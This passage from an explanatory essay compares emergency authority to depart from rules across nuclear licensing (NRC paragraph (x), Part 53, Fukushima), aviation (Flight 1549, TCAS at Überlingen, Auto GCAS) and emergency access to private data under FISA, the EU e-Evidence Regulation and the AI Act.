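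The plant has one hour from the departure to telephone the NRC. The 1982 draft would have required it to call beforehand when time allowed, giving the NRC a chance to object. Both kinds of report are public, so outsiders can see when companies used the clause and how they justified it. Hospitals that give untested blood have no comparable duty to report each release to a federal agency.

In 1982 the Commission said that it would carefully review every departure from a licence and might disagree with some. It would take enforcement action only if the licensee's action was "unreasonable considering all the relevant circumstances". It admitted that it had not given detailed guidance on when departures were allowed or set standards for punishing them, and it asked for comments on both.

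The industry's replies disagreed on whether to define unreasonable departures. Consumers Power wanted an agreed standard. It argued that without one, operators would fear a subjective review and wait until much further into an accident before using the clause. Florida Power & Light, Public Service Indiana and the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering opposed detailed criteria because nobody could list in advance the situations the rule was meant for. Their argument is the stronger one on when to act, since a list of approved departures would, like the technical specifications, omit situations nobody had foreseen.

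The critics did have a point about the standard for judging the decision afterwards, because "all the relevant circumstances" could include facts that came to light only after the accident. Arkansas Power & Light proposed a sentence protecting anyone who acted in good faith and reasonably on the information available at the time. Combustion Engineering asked the NRC to promise to give great weight to how the operator saw the situation. Chilk recorded in *Staff Requirements* (1982) that Commissioner Thomas Roberts also wanted the agency to consider the circumstances carefully before punishing anyone. The clause contains no such protection. Adding it would not have excused carelessness, because the action would still have had to be reasonable.

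### Urgent cases that are not emergencies

Most urgent licence problems put nobody in immediate danger. Suppose a safety pump fails and the repair will take 80 hours, but the specifications allow only 72. After 72 hours the crew must start shutting down the reactor. They can't use paragraph (x) to keep it running, because shutting down is permitted and protects the public.

Shutting down also carries some risk, though. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) describes steady operation at power and complete shutdown as the two safest states, and moving between them can increase risk. In such a case the company can ask for a *notice of enforcement discretion*, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a short time. The licence stays the same, and the NRC may refuse the request.

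The company must show that there was no time to amend the licence and that the problem did not result from poor planning. It must also show that the extra running time will cause no net increase in risk once it has taken precautions, such as posting fire watches or stopping other maintenance. One measure of the risk is the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

*added probability* = (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T*

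Here *F*₀ is the normal yearly frequency of core damage, *F*₁ is the frequency with the equipment out of service and *T* is the length of the exemption in years. Both frequencies leave out the effect of routine maintenance on other equipment. Suppose the broken pump raises the frequency from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000. Eight more hours at power would then add about 1 in 27 million to the probability of core damage. The NRC would weigh this added risk, after allowing for any precautions, against the risk of the shutdown that the notice would avoid.

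This resembles the comparison between waiting and acting in a blood transfusion, except that the company has time to do the calculations. The NRC estimates that the paperwork takes an average of 85 work-hours per response, which would be impractical during an accident. Faster licence amendments are also available, and NRC staff must prefer them whenever time allows.

| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Effect |
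|---|---|---|---|
| Exigent amendment | No time for 30 days of public comment | NRC | Changes the licence after shortened public notice |
| Emergency amendment | Delay would shut the plant, cut its power or stop it returning to full power | NRC | Changes the licence, with public notice afterwards |
| Notice of enforcement discretion | No time for an amendment, and compliance could cause a needless shutdown or other disruption | NRC | Suspends enforcement briefly |
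| Paragraph (x) | Immediate action needed to protect the public | Senior operator or a superior | Permits a departure from the licence |

An "emergency" licence amendment may be granted when only electricity production is at stake, whereas the crew's own power to depart from the licence in an emergency depends on danger to people. The NRC makes the decision on an amendment itself, and can refuse to waive public notice if the company caused the urgency by applying late.

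### Fukushima Daiichi: an order to stop the water

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows what can happen when it is unclear who makes the final decision. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power at the plant, and the crew lost the means to cool Unit 1. Workers used fire engines to pump fresh water into the reactor. When the fresh water ran short the next day, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, had them prepare to use seawater. An explosion damaged the hoses, delaying the seawater pumping until shortly after 7 p.m.

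In Tokyo, Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his advisers were still discussing the plan, including whether it could restart a nuclear chain reaction. An executive of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), who was its liaison at the prime minister's office, telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because Kan had not yet approved the plan. TEPCO's head office went along with this. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give. He then announced over the video link that pumping would stop, but it continued.

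Yoshida had good grounds for continuing to inject water. Overheating fuel needs water, he had no other supply ready, and the people telling him to stop had found no specific danger that outweighed the need for cooling. TEPCO's later analyses suggest that much of the water leaked into other pipes before reaching the core, but he could not have known that.

Yoshida's decision still falls short of an admissible fast decision because he concealed it. For more than two months, the official account was that seawater pumping had begun at about 8:20 p.m. In May it emerged that pumping had started earlier and had then supposedly stopped for 55 minutes. TEPCO did not say until 26 May that it had never stopped. The company gave him a verbal reprimand. He had little choice but to hide the pumping if he wanted it to continue, so the fault lies more with the emergency arrangements than with him.

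The commission appointed by Japan's parliament found in 2012 that the responsibilities of the prime minister's office, the regulators and TEPCO were not clearly divided. It criticised the prime minister's office for intervening directly and disrupting the chain of command, and TEPCO's head office for passing on the politicians' wishes instead of supporting the plant. The government's investigation committee similarly concluded that decisions such as pumping seawater should rest in the first place with the people at the site, who know its condition best.

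The American rule would have prevented part of this, because it gives no politician or regulator a right to approve the crew's action in advance. The Three Mile Island review group had recommended such advance approval, but the NRC rejected it. The liaison, however, was a senior company man, and as the NRC reads the rule, the decision passes to more senior company staff when they are available. Head office is nearly always available by telephone or video link. A company that wants its plant manager to have the final say would need to state in its emergency plan where the chain of command ends.

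### Newer reactors with different operators

The NRC's Part 53 is a newer set of rules for licensing commercial reactors, including advanced designs that need fewer people to run them. Paragraph (h) of the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the conditions of the older clause almost word for word. Part 53 also keeps the one-hour notification, the written event report and the separate clause for national security emergencies.

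The main change in Part 53 is who may approve a departure. The rule distinguishes plants that depend on people to limit the consequences of an accident from "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which are meant to limit them by design, without relying on people. Plants that depend on people keep senior operators, who supervise the other operators and can approve a departure. At a self-reliant plant, a *generally licensed reactor operator* can approve one. These operators complete the company's approved training and hold their licences under a general permission in the regulations, so they do not each apply to the NRC for an individual licence. After a plant has permanently shut down and its fuel has been removed, a certified fuel handler can also approve a departure.

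At a self-reliant plant, the operator who wants to depart from the licence may also be the person who approves the departure. This can already happen with senior operators at older plants, but they must first earn a higher grade of operator's licence. At a self-reliant plant, the protection depends instead on whether the company's training teaches operators why the limits exist, which raises Gilinsky's concern in a new form.

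The NRC has a reasonable case for the change, since a plant that can get through an accident safely without human action should seldom need anyone to depart from its licence. However, the clause exists for accidents that the safety analysis missed, and the claim that the plant can manage without human action comes from that same analysis. An operator who almost never has to intervene will also get little practice at recognising when to do so.

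Under Part 53, an automated control system may block a demand that could threaten safe operation when a plant is adjusting its output to follow demand for electricity. But paragraph (h) still requires a person to approve any departure from the licence.

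## Aircraft: the pilot's emergency authority and automatic collision avoidance

A pilot in an emergency may break flight rules without asking anyone, whereas a reactor crew must first get a senior operator's approval. That requirement would be impractical in flight, because many small aircraft carry only one pilot and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air to wait for approval. Aviation also gives emergency authority to machines. One widely used system issues instructions that pilots must follow, and another takes the controls.

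### What the regulations allow

*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 14, section 91.3) makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on operating the aircraft. In "an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action", the pilot may deviate from any rule in part 91, the general flight rules. This exception does not cover a problem that leaves time to ask air traffic control for a new clearance.

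Section 91.3 lets the pilot deviate from the rules only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". With smoke in the cockpit, a pilot may leave an assigned altitude and turn for the nearest runway without permission, but may not ignore rules unrelated to landing safely. Unlike the clause for reactors, the section does not require the pilot to look first for a permitted action that would meet the emergency. The limit has a similar effect, though, because a pilot who could easily have met the emergency within the rules did not need to break them.

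Afterwards, the pilot has to send a written report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only if the FAA asks for one. The aviation lawyer Kathy Yodice notes in *Reporting Emergencies*, written for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the emergency rule sets no deadline for this report. A separate rule gives a pilot 48 hours to report if air traffic control gave the flight priority and asks for an account. Yodice describes an emergency as something a pilot recognises on seeing it. The pilot therefore decides whether a situation is an emergency, and may never have to explain that decision to anyone.

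Airlines have stricter reporting rules. Section 121.557 of *Flight Operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an airline captain in an emergency take any action "he considers necessary under the circumstances". The captain may deviate from the airline's prescribed procedures, weather minimums and FAA regulations, again only as far as safety requires. The captain must keep air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers fully informed during the flight. Whoever declared the emergency must report any deviation in writing, whether or not the FAA asks, and a captain must do so within 10 days of returning to home base.

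The same section sets out what the dispatcher, who monitors the flight from the ground, may do. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency needing immediate action must tell the captain, find out what the captain has decided and have the decision recorded. The dispatcher may declare the emergency and act alone only if they cannot reach the captain. At Fukushima, head office could reach the plant manager and tried to overrule him. A rule like this would have left the decision with him.

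Drone pilots have almost the same emergency authority as private pilots. Under section 107.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *In-flight emergency*, a remote pilot may deviate from the drone rules as far as the emergency requires and must report the deviation if asked. Nobody is on board a small drone, so the danger is to people on the ground or in other aircraft.

The FAA cannot count how often private and drone pilots use the clause, or how often they use it badly, if most of them never have to report it. However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, fully investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings. Federal law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can examine a pilot's mistakes without deciding who should pay.

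### Flight 1549 by the second

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport with 155 people on board. About two minutes later, the Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese at 2,818 feet above the ground, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, although five people had serious injuries.

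The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The recording ends about three and a half minutes after the geese hit.

| Time after the strike | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Sees both engines slowing | Flying the plane |
| 8 to 10 seconds | Turns on engine ignition, starts the auxiliary power unit | |
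| 12 seconds | Takes the controls | Hands over |
| 17 seconds | Calls for the checklist for loss of both engines | Already has it out |
| 22 seconds | Radios that they are turning back to LaGuardia | |
| 39 seconds | Flies and talks to the controller | Begins the checklist |
| 1 minute | Declines a LaGuardia runway, says they may end up in the Hudson | Continues the checklist |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | Asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey | Continues the checklist |
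| 2 minutes | Tells passengers to brace | Trying to restart the engines |
| 2 minutes 17 seconds | Rules out Teterboro, chooses the river | Trying to restart the left engine |
| 2 minutes 33 seconds | Orders the flaps out | Reports no restart |
| 3 minutes 6 seconds | Asks whether the first officer has any ideas | "Actually not" |

The captain knew the plane's height, speed and position, and he could see that both engines had lost thrust, but he didn't know how badly the birds had damaged them. At 1 minute 14 seconds he thought the left engine was recovering a little. The first officer didn't know how bad the damage was either, so he spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be restarted.

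They used the Engine Dual Failure checklist, which was the closest match in the handbook but a poor one. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time and a crew has many minutes to work. One early step required an airspeed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the plane never exceeded 214. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it, so they never reached the instructions for landing on water at the end. Their training had the same gap, because US Airways practised the double failure at 25,000 feet and at least one engine always restarted in the simulator.

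The captain also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity, within about 10 seconds. The checklist put this step after the restart attempts, and the crew never got that far down the list. Because he did it early, the plane kept full electrical power and the computer protections that help prevent a stall. The NTSB judged the early start critical to the outcome.

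The two pilots had never flown together before that week's trip. The captain had 4,765 hours in A320s and the first officer only 37, but the first officer had just finished his training on the type and knew at once where to find the checklist. After the captain took over, he flew, talked to the controller, chose where to land and prepared for a water landing. This left the first officer free to keep trying to restart the engines, which could have made the water landing unnecessary. They had no time to discuss each choice, and the captain said later that they had to watch and listen to each other and work almost by intuition. He credited the airline's training in *crew resource management*, which teaches crews to share work and speak up.

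### Could the plane have reached a runway?

The NTSB tested this at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. Pilots flew the accident flight in a simulator from a point just before the birds hit and tried to reach a runway. The investigators discarded 5 runs because of bad data or equipment faults. In 8 of the remaining 15, the pilots turned towards an airport immediately and landed successfully. They succeeded in 5 of 7 attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, 2 of 6 at its runway 22 and 1 of 2 at Teterboro.

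The investigators had fully briefed those pilots, so the pilots spent no time recognising the failure, trying to save the engines or comparing airports. To allow for that time, the investigators also had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, the one with the best record, and that attempt failed.

One failed run is weak evidence, because a delayed return with an even chance of success would fail half the time. But the checklist's glide figures support the result. They give an average descent of 1,600 feet per minute, so 35 seconds of gliding would use up about 930 feet, a third of the plane's height when it hit the geese. They also give 2.5 miles of glide for every 1,000 feet, so losing that height would shorten the plane's range by more than 2 miles, and the plane had been heading away from LaGuardia.

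When the investigators' documents became public, CBS News reported that the plane would have made it back, "barely", if the captain had turned at once, but that he would have had little or no time to assess the situation and no way of knowing that he would succeed. Even with perfect foresight, 7 of the 15 attempts failed. A failed attempt could have brought the plane down in one of the most crowded places in the United States. The captain told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had then found himself too low, he would have had nowhere else to go.

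If a failed return would have killed everyone on board, turning back would have been the better choice only if the chance of reaching the runway was higher than each person's chance of surviving a river landing. In the simulator, an immediate turn had about a 53% chance of reaching the runway. After a realistic delay the chance was lower, perhaps close to zero, so even a rather dangerous water landing would have been the better choice. This comparison leaves out the risk to people on the ground, which counts further against turning back.

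The river was dangerous too. The design standard for landing this aircraft on water assumed an angle to the surface of about half a degree. In 12 usable simulator runs, only one pilot managed this, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees and tore its fuselage, which put the rear rafts out of use. The plane carried equipment for long flights over water, though this flight did not require it, and rescuers were close by. Many people might have drowned even if the decision was good, so everyone's survival doesn't prove that it was.

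Hindsight causes trouble in reviews of every kind of emergency. To judge a fast decision fairly, an investigator has to give the simulated pilot the same information and the same delay as the real one, and count the failures of the alternative as well as its successes. A fair review can still find fault. The NTSB endorsed the captain's decision to land on the river and found his flap setting reasonable, but it also found that he let the plane fly 15 to 19 knots too slowly in the last 200 feet, which contributed to the hard landing. It attributed the low speed partly to stress and overload.

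The NTSB also traced some of the difficulty to the equipment. The plane's ground-proximity system gave 15 alerts during the descent, which probably silenced the low-speed warning because they had priority over it. Airbus's separate checklist for landing on water included a step to switch the alerts off, but Airbus left that step out when it merged the instructions into the longer checklist. The NTSB recommended a checklist for double engine failures at low altitude, with points where a crew running out of height can skip ahead.

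### TCAS: a machine that gives instructions

Controllers watching radar and pilots watching the sky normally prevent collisions between aircraft. If they fail, the crews may have less than a minute to notice each other and agree which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Most airliners therefore carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the controller.

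About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay in each reply gives the distance, and the reply itself includes the other aircraft's altitude. From successive replies, TCAS calculates how fast the two aircraft are closing. In its simplest form, the estimated time to closest approach is

*t* = *r* / *c*

where *r* is the distance between the aircraft and *c* is the closing speed. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a nautical mile every 4 seconds, so when they are 35 seconds apart they are nearly 9 nautical miles apart. Measuring danger in seconds gives crews roughly the same time to react however fast the aircraft are closing.

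The simple formula fails when two aircraft drift slowly together. At 1.4 nautical miles apart and closing at 60 knots, they appear to have 84 seconds left, yet a slight turn by either one could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore adds a protected distance *D* around the aircraft:

*t* = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* × *c*)

At cruising height, *D* is 1.1 nautical miles for the most urgent alerts, and the same pair of aircraft now has 32 seconds. If they are already closer than *D*, the test is met at any closing speed. TCAS also checks vertical separation, so it does not issue an alert when one aircraft will pass well above the other.

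At typical cruising heights, TCAS warns of nearby traffic about 48 seconds before the projected closest approach and gives an instruction, called a *resolution advisory*, at about 35 seconds. Lower down, where aircraft routinely fly closer together, it gives the instruction later, as late as 15 seconds before. Close to the ground it gives no resolution advisories. To choose the instruction, it projects a climb and a descent, each starting 5 seconds later to allow for the pilot's reaction, and compares the vertical gap each would leave. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If the gap is not opening fast enough, TCAS can strengthen the instruction.

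In most aircraft the pilot still flies the manoeuvre that TCAS calculates. Nobody can check the calculation in 5 seconds, so TCAS helps only if pilots obey it by default. In 2002 the international rules did not clearly require this.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, both were following valid clearances. The Swiss company Skyguide was responsible for the airspace. One of its controllers in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and some of his equipment was out of service for maintenance.

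The controller noticed the conflict late, and at 21:34:49 he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen, told them again to descend.

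The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Their descent reached about 2,600 feet per minute after TCAS commanded them to increase it, according to the investigators' account quoted on the aviation website Code7700. They reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich at 21:35:19, but the controller did not register the report. In the last seconds the Boeing's copilot twice urged the captain to descend. At 21:35:24 TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster. Eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, records that all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

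Each crew obeyed an authority it had reason to trust. In outline, the possible combinations were:

| | Boeing follows TCAS | Boeing follows its clearance |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS** | One climbs, one descends | One climbs, one stays level |
| **Tupolev follows the controller** | Both descend | One descends, one stays level |

Only one of the four combinations sent both aircraft the same way. The controller's instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS instructions would have worked if both crews had followed them. The crews lacked a shared rule about which instruction to obey. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the German investigators found the international regulations on responding to TCAS instructions ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them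 differently. Skyguide received the most criticism, for its training and safety management.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to it. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall. They must tell the controller about the advisory as soon as they can, and the controller must then stop giving that aircraft instructions until the crew reports that the conflict is over. American rules allow a pilot to deviate from a clearance in response to a resolution advisory without invoking the general emergency clause.

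There are good reasons to follow TCAS rather than the controller here. TCAS updates its data about once a second, usually faster than the controller's radar, and it coordinates both aircraft directly, while a controller has to speak to each crew in turn. The controller can have information that TCAS lacks, such as the position of an aircraft with no working transponder. But that information should be used before the last half-minute, because a crew that spends that time working out which source is better informed will probably lose the time it needs to move.

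Crews may not follow even a clear rule. In a later incident, Swiss investigators found that one crew followed its TCAS instruction at first, then switched to the controller's, creating a high risk of collision. Engineers have improved the software so that it is better at detecting when two aircraft are still converging because one isn't complying, and can reverse the instructions.

### Auto GCAS: a machine that takes the controls

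A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Pilots can also become disoriented in cloud, or fix their attention on another aircraft while their own dives. An instruction may not help a pilot in any of these states. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. The US Air Force developed it with NASA and Lockheed Martin.

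According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the system uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to continually compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground ahead. It starts a recovery "at the last instant". On the F-16, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g), and then returns control to the pilot.

The height at which it must act depends heavily on speed. For a pull-up along a circular arc at constant speed, the height lost is roughly

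*h* = *v*² × (1 − cos *γ*) / *a*

where *v* is the speed, *γ* is the angle of the dive and *a* is the acceleration that bends the path upwards. In a 5 g pull, gravity cancels about 1 g, leaving *a* at about 4 g.

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes how, in March 2021, an F-22 pilot lost sight of his opponent in a practice dogfight and, while looking for him, put the jet into a 42-degree dive towards the Pacific at about 800 mph. The collision avoidance system took over at 4,520 feet, when the jet was less than 6 seconds from the water, and levelled it out at 1,730 feet. The jet lost 2,790 feet, close to the formula's result of about 2,750. At half the speed, the same dive would need a quarter of the height to recover.

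If the system acted much earlier than necessary, it would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they would switch it off. Its developers therefore ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and then prevent collisions. The system acts only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. On the F-16, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the automatic recovery approaches, so an attentive pilot can recover first. The F-22 has a cruder version that treats a minimum altitude set by the pilot as the ground, whereas the F-16 and F-35 versions recalculate the recovery height as the terrain changes.

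*Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), an industry-sponsored article in Defense One, notes that the recovery starts automatically but the pilot can override it. On the F-16, a switch on the control stick interrupts the manoeuvre. This carries some risk, because a disoriented pilot may feel sure that the machine is wrong, but it also protects the pilot if the map or the position data are wrong. An override makes more sense here than with TCAS, where a pilot who does the opposite of what the system instructs can fly into another aircraft whose crew is following its own instruction.

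A needless recovery usually does little more than spoil a manoeuvre, although it could be dangerous in close formation. Authorising this system in advance is therefore much easier to justify than authorising a weapon that fires automatically. Requiring the pilot's approval would also make the system useless when the pilot is unconscious.

Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. In 2020, the count was 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. The US Navy is also set to begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

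Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system, and experts can disagree. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts one, from Alaska in June 2020, when a disoriented pilot had rolled nearly upside down. In the earliest of the disputed cases, in 2016, a pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute without realising it. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, a little under 10 seconds from the water, and he pulled out himself. The Safety Center counts this as a save because he probably would not have noticed in time without the alert. That seems reasonable, although the system only warned him and did not recover the aircraft automatically.

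Failures are harder to assess because the published totals count only saves. Calculating a success rate would also require counts of the crashes the system should have prevented but didn't, and of the times it took control for no reason. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests ending in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Test crews choose their conditions, so these recoveries are not a random sample of real emergencies. If they were, a failure rate above about 1 in 550 would be unlikely. The estimate of the system's potential benefit comes from its developer, AFRL. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of those crashes.

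Auto GCAS also depends on the aircraft's other systems. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea before Taiwan had fitted Auto GCAS to its fleet. Taiwan's older jets used analogue flight controls, and adapting the system to them had taken years. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former F-16 test pilot who thought earlier installation might have prevented several of Taiwan's F-16 losses. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming this crash on the missing system. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer and cannot work if that computer has failed.

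## Private records: emergency access with approval afterwards

Several laws let officials look at someone's private data in an emergency and get approval afterwards, because a judge who finds that they had no good reason can make them stop and delete what they collected. A review of a transfusion of untested blood or a landing on a river can only judge the decision, because neither can be undone.

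### Wiretaps for foreign intelligence

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the US government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone in the country to gather foreign intelligence. In an emergency, section 1805(e) of title 50 of the US Code lets the Attorney General, or one of a few senior officials who may act in the Attorney General's place, authorise a wiretap immediately. That official must reasonably determine that the government needs the information before it could get an order, and that the facts would justify one. The official must also inform a judge of the court when authorising the wiretap and apply for an order within seven days.

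If the judge refuses, or seven days pass without an order, the wiretap must stop. The government then cannot use the intercepted information in a trial or other official proceeding. Officials also may not otherwise use or share information about Americans from the wiretap unless those people consent or the Attorney General approves because the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. The judge must normally notify any American named in the application that the surveillance was authorised, but can postpone or drop this notice for good cause.

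An "emergency" here means that the government would lose the intelligence by waiting for the court, even if no one is in danger. The standard of evidence is the same as for an ordinary order, but the government first decides for itself whether the facts meet it, and a judge reviews that decision afterwards.

In 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales argued that the exception was too slow. He was defending a secret programme in which the National Security Agency had wiretapped international calls without going to the court. He said that before he could approve an emergency wiretap, lawyers at the agency and then at his own department had to be satisfied that it met every requirement of the Act. His concern was reasonable, because people will be tempted to bypass an emergency procedure that takes days. But the delay was a reason to ask Congress for a faster procedure, and Congress had already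 shown that it would loosen the rules. In 2001 it had extended the deadline for applying to the court from 24 hours to 72. It extended the deadline again in 2008, to seven days.

Attorneys General rarely used the exception before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2003 John Ashcroft told the Senate that he had signed more than 170 emergency authorisations since the attacks, over three times as many as his predecessors had signed in 23 years. The Justice Department reports to committees of Congress how many emergency wiretaps it starts and how many the court then approves or denies. The annual public statistics generally cover only court orders and targets, so outsiders cannot tell how often a judge refuses to approve an emergency wiretap.

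### User data across European borders

Police in Europe increasingly need data held by companies in other countries. The Brussels Times' *Europol warns sharp rise in data requests exposes fragility* describes a report by two EU agencies, Europol and Eurojust, which found that more than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for such data. The number of requests was 3.5 times the 2018 figure, emergency requests had also increased, and judicial authorities often found the existing procedures slow.

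Regulation 2023/1543, the e-Evidence Regulation, lets authorities send a binding order directly to the company. It took effect on 18 August 2026, and *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) calls it a major change in how authorities obtain evidence across borders. But *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (Loupia, 2026) reported in September that German and Italian judges could use the new orders while French judges could not, because France had not passed the necessary national law.

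Under the text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, an online collection of laws, a company normally has up to ten days to hand over data, but eight hours in an emergency. An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose loss would create such a threat. The order must explain why the case counts as an emergency.

Two checks normally come before the company sends any data. First, a judge must issue or validate the order, though a prosecutor can do so for less revealing data. Second, if the order is for messages, or for records of whom someone contacted and when, the authorities in the company's country usually get ten days to object. Either check can be postponed in an emergency, but the two exceptions cover different kinds of data.

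Police and other investigating authorities may issue an order before a judge or prosecutor validates it only to find out who is behind an account, or to make a company preserve data without handing it over. They may do this only if they cannot get validation in time and national law allows the same in a purely domestic case. They then have at most 48 hours to seek validation. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, they must withdraw the order immediately and delete the data or otherwise restrict its use.

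Police who want the content of messages need a judge's approval first, even in an emergency. The Regulation instead postpones the second check, in which the authorities in the company's country have 96 hours to object. They can object if, for example, rules on press freedom protect the data or the order would clearly breach a fundamental right. If they object, the police must delete the data, restrict its use or follow the conditions those authorities set.

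Suppose police send an emergency order to a company in Ireland at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company must answer by 5 p.m. that day. If the police asked for the name behind an account, they have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to seek validation. If they asked for messages, a judge has already approved the order, and the Irish authorities have until 9 a.m. on Friday to object, by which time the police may have had the messages for 88 hours.

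Requiring a judge's approval before access makes sense for the most revealing data, but disclosing a name can also do a lot of harm. If officers learn who runs an anonymous account that accuses them of corruption, they will still know after the name is deleted from the file.

### Live facial recognition in public places

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with those of people the police are looking for. The EU's AI Act bans police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing a terrorist attack and locating people suspected of certain serious crimes. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

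Article 5 of the Act requires approval before each use, either from a court or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In "a duly justified situation of urgency", police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the trigger more narrowly, limiting urgency to cases in which it was "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval first. Under the rest of the recital, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, police should keep such use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not apply earlier. Without that explanation, police could create the urgency themselves by waiting. The US nuclear regulator guards against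 the same tactic when a power company applies late for a licence change.

Sweden now has a national law of this kind. Its starting date is 1 July 2026, according to the Swedish parliament's summary, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. Police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, but *SFS 2026:806* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) allows the police or the Security Service to start without one if delay would be dangerous. They must record the use and their reasons for not waiting, and apply for a permit within 24 hours. A prosecutor must revoke a permit as soon as the grounds for it no longer hold.

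A separate Swedish ordinance, *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), requires every use of real-time facial recognition to be reported to the national privacy authority. The authority can therefore notice a pattern of unnecessary emergency use even if prosecutors approve each case. Gräsberg reported in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2026) that the technology would be in use in Malmö by the autumn.

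A Swedish prosecutor may not be independent enough to give approval under the AI Act. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about telephone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot be the independent authority that approves police access to the data. That case concerned a different law, but the AI Act's requirement is similar, so a defendant could reasonably raise the same objection.

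Other countries are following. In July 2026 the German parliament voted to let the federal police use live facial recognition when there is urgent danger to the state or to a person. *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* (Biometric Update) reports that too few members were present for the vote to be final, and that an opposition party warned the bill would normalize excessive surveillance. Italy had switched its system on by October. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports a similar warning from the EU's rights agency that exceptional measures soon come to feel routine.

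### What happens while the judge decides

| | US intelligence wiretap | EU order for user data | EU live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act first | Attorney General or a senior stand-in | Police or another investigating authority | Police |
| What makes it urgent | The government needs the information before it could get an order | Imminent threat to people, or to infrastructure they depend on | Approval was impossible to get first |
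| Deadline | 7 days to apply and to have an order | 48 hours to seek validation | 24 hours to request approval |
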